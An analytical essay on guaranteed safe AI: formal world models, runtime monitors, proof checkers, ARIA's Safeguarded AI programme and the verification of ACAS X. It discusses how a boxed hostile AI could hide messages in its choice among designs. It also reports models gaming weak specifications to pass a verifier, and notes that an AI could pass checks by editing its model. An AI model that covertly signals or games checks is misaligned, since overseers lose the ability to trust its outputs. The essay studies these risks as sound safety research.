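Ammann's version of the reply covers more kinds of uncertainty than the tank example. In the model she wants, some quantities have probabilities, others have only a range, and sometimes the probability itself has only a range (imprecise probability). For example, the tank's engineers might know that the drain sticks at most once in 10,000 alarms, whatever the inflow, and know nothing about the inflow except its maximum. They could then prove that the chance of an overflow is at most 1 in 10,000 per alarm, however the AI system uses the inlet.

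In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple similarly described a world model as something that supports proofs, not as a simulator. Nobody could use it to predict the weather 15 years ahead, but it might let someone prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%.

Ammann's most ambitious example is a guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. Critics had argued that showing a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating a whole human body. She replies that only exact predictions, such as how often a patient will cough, require this. For the guarantee, it is enough to pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to show that in no pair could the viral protein help the virus get into the cell. Each check covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres.

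This model is deliberately cautious, and Ammann notes that it would forbid some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. She suggests a second stage to allow some of them. Researchers would look for an antibody that neutralises each protein the check has flagged, and DNA suppliers would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody can exist. She says all this is too hard for current technology. The approach would also miss some dangers, since a virus that destroys wheat could do great harm without entering a human cell.

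Dalrymple prefers to avoid the biological question. In the interview he imagined a very capable AI system running factories that make protective masks and air-filtering equipment in huge quantities. People would only have to prove that the factories make masks and cannot make, say, drones, without proving anything about viruses. This is a clever way to keep a specification narrow, but it protects people only against the dangers that masks stop.

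Ammann limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well and in which chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She thinks it suits the management of electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless there are so many of them that their differences average out. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple gives much the same list and adds aerospace and the manufacture of medicines. He calls it a fortunate coincidence that so many well-defined problems concern critical infrastructure, where reliability matters most.

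Narrow models can also cover more together than any of them does alone. Dalrymple mentions assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each part of a system assumes certain limits on the neighbouring parts and guarantees other limits in return. The proof for the storage tank, for example, assumes that the inflow never exceeds 0.04. A separate proof about the pumping station could guarantee that limit, so the engineers would no longer have to take it on trust. Ammann hopes for a looser kind of breadth, from many separate applications produced by the same process.

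Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The tank example shows that this is too strong as a general claim, though he also complained that advocates argue for feasibility using closed, well-understood cases like this one. Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems capable enough to exploit human psychology, and another reader asked her how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of that. Her design tries to avoid needing one by not letting people talk to the AI system and giving them only solutions that have passed the verifier. This seems a reasonable answer, but it rules out every use of AI that consists of talking to people.

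### Monitors and fallback controllers

Because the model may turn out to be wrong after the proof is complete, most versions of the proposal include a runtime monitor. The monitor compares observations with the model while the system is running and triggers a fallback when they disagree. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, monitors check that the car is still in the conditions the world model assumes. If it is not, a backup system takes over, with its own smaller safety specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions.

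The storage tank could have a flow meter that reads the inflow once a second and a shut-off valve that closes the inlet within 5 seconds. The fallback assumes that the pump cannot physically deliver more than 0.10 cubic metres a second, which is a weaker assumption than the original model's. At that rate the water rises 5 centimetres a second. If the pump suddenly runs at full power, the meter may take 1 second to show it and the valve 5 more to close, so the water rises by up to 30 centimetres. This is harmless if the level was 1.7 metres or lower. If it was 1.9 metres, the water reaches the limit after 2 seconds, before the valve has closed or the drain has opened, and the tank overflows even though the monitor worked correctly.

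A monitor is therefore useful only while the fallback can still bring the system back to safety. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which checks for this condition. An advanced controller, which can be an AI system that nobody understands, runs alongside a simple baseline controller that serves as the fallback. The verifier only has to show that over the next two steps or so, the system will stay in states from which the baseline controller could bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe in general. If the system might leave those states, the baseline controller takes over first.

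In the tank, the baseline controller only closes the inlet. The water may rise 25 centimetres while the valve closes, and another 5 centimetres between readings. If the controller closes the inlet whenever a reading is above 1.7 metres, the water can never go above 2.0 metres. The proof holds even for an inflow of 0.10, well above the 0.06 at which the alarm and the drain failed, but the tank loses 20 centimetres of usable depth. Whether caution makes a guarantee vacuous therefore depends on the baseline controller as well as the model.

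Closing the inlet is always safe, which helps a great deal. A car on a motorway cannot simply stop, and shutting down an electrical grid itself does harm. Some actions have no fallback at all, because nobody can take back an escaped organism or a published recipe for a weapon. These are also the cases that worry people most about capable AI.

Developers can reduce the risk further by limiting how long a system runs before they verify it again. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, that lower bound is about 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. The value of ε is hard to justify, because an AI system that looks for unusual ways to reach its goal may get into situations where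 the model is wrong far more often than it was in tests.

Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but thinks it undermines the claim to a guarantee, because monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if people really believed they had one. He is right about unconditional guarantees. But Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee that holds relative to a world model, and a monitor checks whether that model still applies. If the fallback has its own proof under weaker assumptions, the combination is also safer than either part alone.

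The objection still counts against the name "guaranteed safe AI". One researcher who works on the approach sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and conceded in the same discussion that the word "guaranteed" does not convey this.

### How much work fits

The reader who asked Ammann about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only tasks whose solutions people can verify as sound and unique. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple estimated that tasks for which someone could write a specification with a unique solution generate 5 to 12% of GDP.

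He asks for unique solutions because he has in mind an AI system far more intelligent than people, locked in a secure computer and possibly hostile. If many designs for a mask meet the specification, the AI can choose among them, and its choice could carry a hidden message or weakness. With 1,024 acceptable designs, the choice carries 10 bits of information. If only one design is acceptable, the AI can either supply it or refuse, so its response carries at most one bit.

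To narrow the options to a single design, people would add perhaps 50 more criteria in order of priority, such as the smoothest shape and the most even curvature, even though they do not care about most of them. The AI would then have to prove that no other design meets the criteria as well as its own. Ammann would also accept a weaker rule that only limits how much information the choice of design can carry.

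The estimate is hard to assess because Dalrymple introduced it as a guess and gave no method, breakdown by industry or indication of whose GDP he meant. It could be too high, because he was counting tasks for which people could write such a specification given enough time. Very few of these specifications exist, and each would also need a world model that people trust.

It could also be too low as a measure of where narrow, cautious models are useful. The storage tank problem has no unique solution, since the AI may run the inlet in countless ways, but the proof still works. Most industrial control systems do not need a unique answer, which is a precaution against a hostile superintelligence.

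Even if the figure is right, it leaves out 88 to 95% of GDP. Dalrymple called the share "a lot", but far less than AI could do without the restriction. This supports the critics' prediction that developers will not accept the loss of performance, at least for the strictest version of the proposal. Dalrymple no longer expects the world's AI developers to agree to it. He has left ARIA, and now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use the same formal tools to prove things to one another and to defend against dangerous systems. The work he funded at ARIA has so far produced mostly theory, and he expects the first useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

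## The reply that machines can write the formal models

The second reply accepts that people cannot write enough formal models by hand, and proposes that AI systems write them. Answering critics in 2025, Ammann argued that the bitter lesson is a case against heuristics that people hard-code, and that people misread it as a case against everything symbolic. She took it to favour whatever improves with more parallel computation, above all learning and search. A language model that drafts formal models relies on both, because it learned to write code from data, and trying out many drafts is search. This fits Sutton's advice to build in only search and learning procedures, since that advice does not rule out programs or equations as the results.

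If Ammann is right, the speed of human labour no longer has to limit how fast formal models improve. Her reply does not address the critics' other claim, that the model must predict about as well as the AI it checks. She also does not want to automate the work completely, because a misaligned AI system could plant errors in the model. She would have narrow AI systems assist human experts, who would still audit the whole result. This plan assumes that the experts can keep up with the AI systems.

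### How a language model writes a world model

Researchers call the product a code world model. It is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The evidence for it is a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and what followed. The usual method has five steps:

1. A language model reads some recorded transitions, often together with a written description of the rules, and writes a program.
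2. A test harness runs the program on each recorded state and action and compares the prediction with what really happened.
3. Each mismatch is a counterexample. The harness sends it back to the language model with a request for a repaired program.
4. A search procedure chooses which draft to repair next. It keeps the earlier drafts and favours those that pass many tests or have had few repairs, so one bad repair does not ruin the effort.
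5. The cycle ends when a draft passes every test or the budget runs out. A planner can then try out actions in the program before taking them in reality.

A first draft of the model for the storage tank with the alarm and the drain might make the level rise each second by the inflow divided by the floor area. That matches every record until the drain opens. With 0.04 cubic metres a second flowing in and 0.05 flowing out, the draft predicts a rise of 2 centimetres over the next second, but the record shows a fall of half a centimetre. The language model then has to add a rule for the drain.

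The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) stresses that the language model writes the code but the code makes the predictions. The same input therefore always gives the same output, and people can inspect the program and in principle prove things about it. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), points out that running the program also takes little compute, because no prediction needs a call to a large neural network.

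### Results in games

WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024) was an early system of this kind, and Ammann cited it as evidence that the capability was arriving. It worked in simple grid worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to fetch a key. WorldCoder's program for it was under 100 lines long and let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that do not exist in the game. The planner that used this program never reached the key.

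WorldCoder searches for one program that describes everything, and this becomes very hard as the game grows. PoE-World has the language model write hundreds of small programs instead. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system turns each program's output into a probability distribution pᵢ over what happens next and combines them all:

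p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

The system fits the exponents θ, which serve as the programs' weights, to recorded play and deletes any program whose weight is too low. It built a model of Montezuma's Revenge with more than 4,000 lines of code from a demonstration lasting less than a minute. A planner using this model succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on a rearranged level for which it had no demonstration. A neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, never reached the key in 20 million steps.

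The result was different in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The planner with PoE-World's model scored about −12, which was better than the neural network's score after 100,000 steps, but the network scored 17 after 20 million steps. The programs made much better use of a little data, and the network overtook them once it had plenty, roughly as Sutton would have predicted.

PoE-World also relies on human knowledge that Sutton wanted to leave out. Separate software has to supply a list of objects with their positions and speeds, because the system does not process the screen image itself. This software was so unreliable that the researchers had to patch it by hand for every game, which is why they tested only two. The model also predicted poorly, getting the complete next state right on only 31% of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge. The paper says the model tends to over-approximate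 the possible futures, but does not prove that the real future is always among them.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved on to games with opponents, chance and hidden cards in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of each game and records of five plays of it. They used ten games, four of which they had invented so that the model could not have seen code for them. The model wrote a correct program for each of the five games without hidden information. Among the others, Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, took about 4 calls to the model on average, and a new card game called Hand of War took 144. The model failed on gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls, its program still failed about a fifth of the tests.

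A planner then used each program to simulate 1,000 continuations before every move. In nine of the ten games, it beat or equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly, though the gin rummy result mostly reflects how badly Gemini played. In the games without hidden information, the planner was also competitive against the same planner running on the game's real code. The same language model was thus more useful when it wrote the rules and a planner searched for good moves than when it chose the moves itself.

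*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) is the most informative successor so far. It compares four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The first version kept notes about the game in ordinary text. The second had to maintain a program that modelled the game, and the third also received regular prompts to simplify its program. The fourth had to simplify its program too, and the program also had to reproduce every recorded observation exactly. All four versions could write and run short scripts.

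With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort, the version with exact replay came first every time, though sometimes narrowly and at a substantially higher cost. Using a stronger language model or more effort often mattered more than the choice of version. In a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay version completed every level with fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. But at the highest effort, the version with text notes also completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the baseline.

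These results support Ammann, because the agents became better modellers as general language models improved, without special training in world modelling. They also suggest that a strong enough agent may not need an explicit model to play well, though a safety proof still needs one, because nobody can prove a theorem from informal notes. Rodionov cautions that the public games are the benchmark's easier demonstration set, that GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than those games, and that he did not test the hidden games.

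All of these worlds are very small. Leduc poker has 3 possible actions and tic-tac-toe has 9. The largest game that Lehrach and colleagues used, a variant of chess, has 5,555. Each of these games runs as a computer program, so an exact program exists for the language model to find. Nobody can count on finding an exact program for a power grid or a cell culture. *Code World Model* (2026) tries to combine explicit rules with richer surroundings. A coding agent keeps the rules of a virtual world in a program, and a learned video model draws the world. This makes the world look more detailed, but the agent still makes up the rules.

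### Perfect test scores with a rule missing

A program can reproduce every recorded transition and still be wrong about the ones nobody recorded. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures the harm such errors can do by adding a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decides only 2.5% of games when players move at random, but about half the games between competent players. A language model that had not been told about the rule wrote a program that scored 100% on its test on random games. The program was also right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited.

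A planner whose model lacked the rule still won fewer games. Over 4,800 games, it won 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in a fair match. Aguilar Martín measured this with a hand-made substitute that lacked the same rule, then confirmed that the language model's program did at least as badly.

He sums up the risk in a formula. If a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, and the test consists of N random games, then

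expected harm = (cost of lacking the rule) × (1 − r)ᴺ.

The second factor is the probability that the rule never comes up in the test. For r = 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. If the rule came up once in a million random games, a tester would need about 3 million games for a 95% chance of seeing it.

More examples did not repair the program. The GPT-5.4 models in the study translated the rules they were told about but did not work out the missing rule, even from examples that showed it. Rodionov's agents did discover unstated rules, but they could run their own experiments, and their games are meant to be learned that way. Testing positions that competent players reach helped more. In a second game, which Aguilar Martín designed so that random testing would miss faults, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from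 2,000 random games. After he replaced one of those games with one played by a trusted expert program, 4 of 8,190 checks failed, exposing the fault.

When a safety proof relies on the model, the AI system being controlled may be the competent player that finds such rare states. Testing against records also rewards a program for matching the recorded data exactly, but a proof needs a sound model, one that covers everything the real system can do. If the storage tank's inflow never exceeded 0.03 cubic metres a second during the recording, a program that uses 0.03 as the maximum passes every test, but a proof based on it fails once the pump runs at 0.04. Someone has to work out the wider limit from the pump's design or from physics.

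### Untrusted search and trusted checking

Replaying a record tests a world model against a finite number of observations. Another kind of check covers every behaviour the model allows, to find any that breaks the safety specification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes putting this check inside the loop. The language model would write its world model in PRISM, a formal language for systems that involve chance. A model checker, a program that analyses all the states such a model can reach, would then look for violations and return any it found as counterexamples. The language model would revise its program or its plan and try again.

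In Delgrange's example, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting anyone. When a corridor is blocked, the language model rewrites the specification and the world model, and the checker examines both before the robot takes another route. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. If the language model can edit the world model until the specification holds, the easiest way to pass the check may be to remove the forklifts from the model, so observations of the real warehouse have to constrain every revision.

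Once the model and specification are fixed, any system may search for the proof, even a hostile one, because people only have to trust the small checker, the specification and the world model. This division suits the bitter lesson well, because the search can use as much computation and learning as is available, while the checker hardly needs to change.

In recent experiments, search and learning made language models better at writing formally verified programs. For *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, Tan (2026) trained openly available models to write programs with proofs in Dafny, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted their work. Their success rate appeared to rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that they had learned to exploit weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a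 sorting program only requires the output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. After Tan removed such tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's feedback over several attempts, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Better search helped even without further training. Tan had a language model break each Lean task into smaller goals and repair failed proofs, and success on a first set of tasks rose from 46.2% to 69.2%. Results on tasks from a real cryptography library remained weak.

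In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is much harder for AI systems to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Tan's results support this claim about proofs, but the systems cheated in the specifications instead. A world model is vulnerable to the same kind of cheating, since one false assumption can make almost anything easy to prove.

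### Learned certificates

Some certificates consist of a single function with the right properties, and a neural network can learn one. The storage tank has a simple example. Let h be the water level in metres and s the longest time, in seconds, that can still pass before the drain opens. Before the alarm s is 5, and once the drain is open it is 0. Define

V = h + 0.02 s,

which is the highest level the water could reach before the drain starts working. V is never lower than h. Before the alarm, h is below 1.9, so V is below 2.0. After the alarm V cannot rise, because each second adds at most 0.02 to h and takes 1 off s, and once the drain is open the level falls. V therefore never exceeds 2.0, and neither does the water.

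Checking these statements takes a minute, but finding V required some understanding of the tank. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, writing such a function by hand is hopeless. In the 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as V. A checker then has to establish the required properties for every state the model allows. Any state it finds where they fail goes into the next round of training. Once the check succeeds, it no longer matters how the network arrived at its answer. The classic hand-written counterpart is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding one proves that the system will settle down.

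According to Delgrange, existing methods for combining learning with verification, including learned certificates, need an accurate explicit model of whatever matters for safety, need complete knowledge of how the system changes, or do not scale to large domains. The tank example shows why a model is necessary, since the figures 0.02 and 5 in V come from the world model. Learning a certificate saves the work of finding a proof, but someone or something must still find a true model.

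### Dalrymple's view of world models

Dalrymple uses "world model" to mean a model that supports proofs, not a simulator. A neural network may contribute where the proof limits the network's error. His example uses the equations of fluid flow, but a simpler equation makes the idea easier to follow.

Suppose hot water cools in a room at 20 degrees, and its temperature T changes at the rate −k(T − 20), where k is 0.01 per minute. A neural network proposes a curve u for the temperature over time. A checker substitutes u into the equation and finds that u's rate of change never differs from −k(u − 20) by more than 0.002 degrees per minute. If u also starts at the right temperature, it can never be more than 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2 degrees from the true curve, because cooling continually shrinks any error. The checker needs no information about the network, but it must establish the 0.002 bound at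 every moment, not only at sampled ones.

This works less well where errors grow. If small errors grew at the same rate as the cooling water shrinks them, the limit after ten hours would be about 80 degrees instead of 0.2. Errors grow like this in the chaotic systems that Ammann leaves out.

Dalrymple also explained on The Cognitive Revolution why he thinks people can keep the basic assumptions explicit. He argued that the best scientific theories are short, while the best engineering designs, such as a graphics processor with billions of components, are too complicated for anyone to understand. He expects the proofs to be incomprehensible too, but they would rest on scientific statements that the research community could just about understand. Physicists have tested these statements far beyond the energies and distances that matter for infrastructure. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands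 of scientists would have to audit the statements with the help of AI.

This is close to the opposite of Sutton's view that the world is endlessly complex, although both views can be partly right. The laws of electricity are short, but a model of a particular grid must also include every line, transformer and switch, and some limit on what its operators and customers may do. Dalrymple himself noted that some of the known laws are not in a form that computers can feasibly use.

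### ARIA changes course

The British Safeguarded AI programme has already had to decide which parts of its plan would become unnecessary as AI scaled. It originally had three parts: tools for writing and checking formal models, a machine-learning strand to develop specialised AI systems that would use the tools, and applications. In November 2025, shortly before applications for the second phase of the machine-learning strand were due to close, Dalrymple cancelled the selection. He told ARIA that he would more likely than not have chosen no team. The last four or five frontier models had each exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive "by default".

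The new programme thesis of May 2026 moved to the tools the £18m set aside for fine-tuning (further training of existing AI models for a special purpose). Ammann, who became programme director after Dalrymple announced his departure in April, gave a second reason for the new direction. He said that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple estimated in 2022 that his plan would take five to ten years, but he now says it would already have to be ready to serve its original purpose.

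By cancelling the strand, the programme conceded the bitter lesson for specialised AI. General models trained at scale had made a purpose-built system look like a poor investment before anyone had chosen a team to build it. The programme kept its commitment to explicit models, which is consistent with that concession because, although better language models can write more of the formal models and proofs, people still need a language with exact meaning to express them and a checker they trust.

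The tools may be more vulnerable to the objection. Ammann's thesis argues that committing to any one existing way of modelling, such as differential equations or Markov processes, would limit later applications too early. The programme's mathematicians are therefore designing a common foundation in which AI agents and experts can express all these kinds of model. Sutton might approve of the reasoning, but the foundation is still a human design, and capable AI systems may work better with something else. The proof checker is less vulnerable, because a learned system could improve on a correct one only by making it faster.

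In the mid-2026 interview, Dalrymple said that the programme's work on world modelling was still theory, with nothing yet to try out. He expected a document of several hundred pages in September that would set out the mathematics for large models combining different scales and kinds of modelling. Programmers had begun work on Kolm, a database meant to check proofs piece by piece while many AI agents build them together. In 2025, Dalrymple's favoured first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems, and cybersecurity is now the programme's initial focus. A firewall would be useful, but it would test machine-written proofs about software much more than machine-written models of the physical world.

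The tools were fully funded by May 2026, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to end in late 2027. One open question in Ammann's thesis is how much of the formal work AI agents can take over, which depends on how reliable and well aligned they turn out to be.

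## Whether the lesson covers safety evidence or only performance

Every contest in Sutton's essay had a score, such as games won or words recognised, and the methods that used more computation won by scoring higher. Safety evidence, which is the models, proofs, tests and records that people offer to show that a system is safe, has to meet other standards as well. The reasoning has to be sound, outsiders such as regulators have to be able to inspect it, and it has to hold in the worst case, even if that case is very rare.

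György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, distinguish a good average score from worst-case correctness. Statistical learning minimises the average error ℓ(x) over some distribution of inputs x, while exact learning aims for the right answer on every input and so minimises the maximum of ℓ(x).

One of the paper's examples is a program that compares two numbers. It might answer "yes" when the first number is larger, or when it is larger or equal. These two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random 32-bit numbers happens about once in 4.3 billion pairs. After a billion random examples, there is a 79% chance that a learner has seen no equal pair, in which case the examples don't show which rule is right. Either rule would score almost perfectly on average. The paper is mainly about teaching AI systems to reason, but it also mentions safety,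 saying that as societies give AI systems more agency, even very unlikely mistakes become unacceptable if they could be catastrophic.

### Arguments for and against extending the lesson

The simplest defence of hand-built models is that the bitter lesson does not apply to safety evidence. Sutton's historical examples compare how well methods perform, and none compares the evidence that they are safe. People can be unable to predict when a method will fail even if it performs best in every one of his examples, as the hidden weaknesses of very strong Go programs illustrate.

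Critics can answer that a safety proof is poor evidence if its world model is wrong. People build that model from their own ideas about space, objects and other agents, which Sutton warned against building in. If such ideas misled computer vision researchers, they may also mislead the engineers who write safety models.

Critics can also argue that if a learned controller works much better than one that engineers can verify, operators will buy the learned one, and the proof about the other will protect nobody. This argument applies even if the formal model is accurate, so it is harder to answer by modeling more cautiously. The best answer would be to produce good safety evidence about the system operators adopt, after they have adopted it.

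### Models that define and models that can be false

Some models cannot be wrong about their subject because they define it. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, so watching more games could not prove the rules wrong. A neural network trained to imitate the rules can at best match them. Similarly, the kernel of a proof checker, the small program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof, implements the rules that define a valid step. The kernel can contain a programming error, but people would find it by comparing the program with the rules, without collecting data about the world.

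A model that defines a system's rules survives scaling because more computation improves what works within the rules without changing them. György and colleagues point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for formal proofs. If its learned part performs badly, the search takes longer, but the system doesn't produce a wrong proof. They say the same of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its guarantee is much weaker, though, because the rules only ensure that its moves are legal, and a legal move can lose the game.

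Models of physics or traffic are empirical, so they can be false. A statement that pilots respond to a warning within 5 seconds may fit every flight so far and fail on the next. The rules of chess have lasted a long time, but that is no evidence for such a statement. Skalse's example of a simple model for checking a chess program and the success of proof checkers in mathematics therefore do little to show that hand-written models of the physical world will last.

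Even a perfect kernel can only check inputs written in its formal language. György and colleagues note that a learned system must first translate sensor data or ordinary text into that language, and the checker does not catch translation errors. They cite a system that translated mathematics into formal language correctly 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

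Most safety models contain both definitions and factual claims. In aviation, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This is a definition, so it can be badly chosen but not false. A statement about how quickly pilots respond to a warning is a factual claim and can be false.

### What ACAS X replaced and what it kept

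Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test because a computed system has replaced a hand-written one, and researchers then tried to prove properties of the replacement. Large airliners carry TCAS, a device that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing it in the 1970s, and engineers based its logic on the geometry of flight paths. Its successor, ACAS X, uses optimised logic instead of rules and heuristics. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, Maggard (2023) says that ACAS X lowers the probability of near-collisions and gives fewer unnecessary alerts.

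To make the new logic, engineers wrote a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for each action. Here, it gives the probability that two aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without a warning. The engineers assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to every warning, because needless warnings disrupt pilots. A computer then calculated the expected total penalty of each warning in each situation on a grid and stored the results in a large table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries, adjusts for factors such as how close the ground is, and gives the pilot the warning with the lowest expected penalty.

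Computing the ACAS X policy did not require a neural network. Computation replaced the hand-written policy, as Sutton would have predicted, but people still wrote the model of how aircraft behave and chose the penalties and the 16 advisories. ACAS X resembles the chess programs in Sutton's essay, which searched within rules that people supplied, except that its model of air traffic can be wrong.

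### How researchers checked the table

The new table was harder to verify than a short set of rules. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) remark that companies rarely design industrial systems for verification. They could not prove the table correct entry by entry, so they built a second, much simpler model and used it to work out when each advisory is safe.

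The model assumes that the intruder, the other aircraft, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's aircraft also keeps a straight course when seen from above, but its vertical speed may change. The pilot begins to comply within a set delay, accelerates at least as hard as the advisory requires, and may climb or descend faster than it specifies.

Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. In the model, she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until she reaches that rate. If she responds at once, she is 100 feet higher within about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe as long as the other aircraft takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. If she may take 3 seconds to respond, the proof has to allow for her accelerating downwards at a third of gravity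 during that time, and she may then need about 17 seconds in total to gain the 100 feet.

An advisory's safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which the advisory is safe. The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no near-collision can occur in the model if every advisory is issued from within its safe region. They first defined the region by a condition on every future moment, which made the proof easier. They then derived an equivalent formula without that condition, so a computer can check a table entry with simple arithmetic.

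The computer compared this formula with all 648,591,384,375 grid points in run 13, a version of the table. With a 3-second delay, either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory could have been safe at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory was unsafe but a different one would have been safe.

A second comparison, which assumed that the pilot responds at once, gave similar percentages. In one flagged case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. If both carry on, they pass through the same altitude while still more than 1,800 feet apart. The table advises the pilot not to climb, and levelling off puts the two aircraft on course for a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing,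 which the developers then set out to improve.

The 2.3% counts rare and common situations equally, so it is not a failure rate. The model assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while ACAS X would often have corrected a bad first advisory with a second one. Some of the cautious safe regions also produced false alarms. But the check left out sensor errors, turning aircraft, adjustments made in flight and all positions between grid points.

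The researchers had earlier examined 4,461,600 head-on encounters in run 12. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the table's advisory failed the check in 44,306 of them, about 1%, and that another advisory would have been safe in 32,782 of those. The ACAS X developers had independently found some of the same problems by simulation.

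This is good evidence that people can check a winning system with a hand-built model. The safe regions do not depend on how the table was produced, so the researchers could reuse them when run 13 replaced run 12. This is a small example of a simple model remaining useful after a controller was replaced, although the two runs were versions of one table rather than successive generations of AI.

The method also relies on listing the situations. Even a neural network that only compares two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 28 million times the number of grid points in run 13. Listing every input to a large language model is infeasible.

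### What regulators accepted

EUROCAE, which sets European standards for aviation electronics, published *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018), a minimum performance standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020. Maggard states that US operating rules allow ACAS Xa in place of TCAS, but by September 2023 nobody had applied for certification under the FAA standard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large passenger aircraft in Europe to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS.

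The European regulation does not require a proof about safe regions. The FAA requires strict software development for parts whose failure could cause a wrong advisory, or a missing one without warning the crew. Meeting this requirement gives evidence of how carefully developers wrote and tested the code. The FAA also regards TCAS as a supplement to the pilot, who remains mainly responsible for avoiding collisions, so it has less reason to demand a guarantee.

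The FAA nevertheless paid for the work by Jeannin and colleagues, which improved the design of ACAS X. The case therefore gives mixed support to guaranteed safe AI. The proof was useful evidence and practical enough to apply to an industrial system, but ACAS X did not need it to be allowed on aircraft.

### Proof in a doubtful model against testing

A critic might prefer large-scale testing to a proof whose assumptions are doubtful. A test can run the whole system, including the sensors, the interpolation and the in-flight adjustments that Jeannin and colleagues left out. Researchers have tested ACAS X in simulations that include recorded flights, in which real pilots turn and change speed.

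Accidents strengthen this argument because they often begin with something that a proof would have ruled out by assumption. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting orders. In 2006, two others collided over Brazil after one crew failed to notice that its transponder and TCAS were not working. A proof that pilots are safe if they follow TCAS advisories covers neither accident.

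It would not have covered the 2025 collision over the Potomac in Washington either. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, the FAA's TCAS manager told investigators that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have issued instructions to climb or descend, because both suppress them at low altitude.

Simulated tests can miss these causes as well. A simulator in which the transponder always works will never show what happens when the transponder is off, no matter how many encounters it runs. A simulator is also a model of the world, so using simulation instead of proof still leaves the risk that the model is false. Only experience with real aircraft removes that risk, and that experience accumulates slowly.

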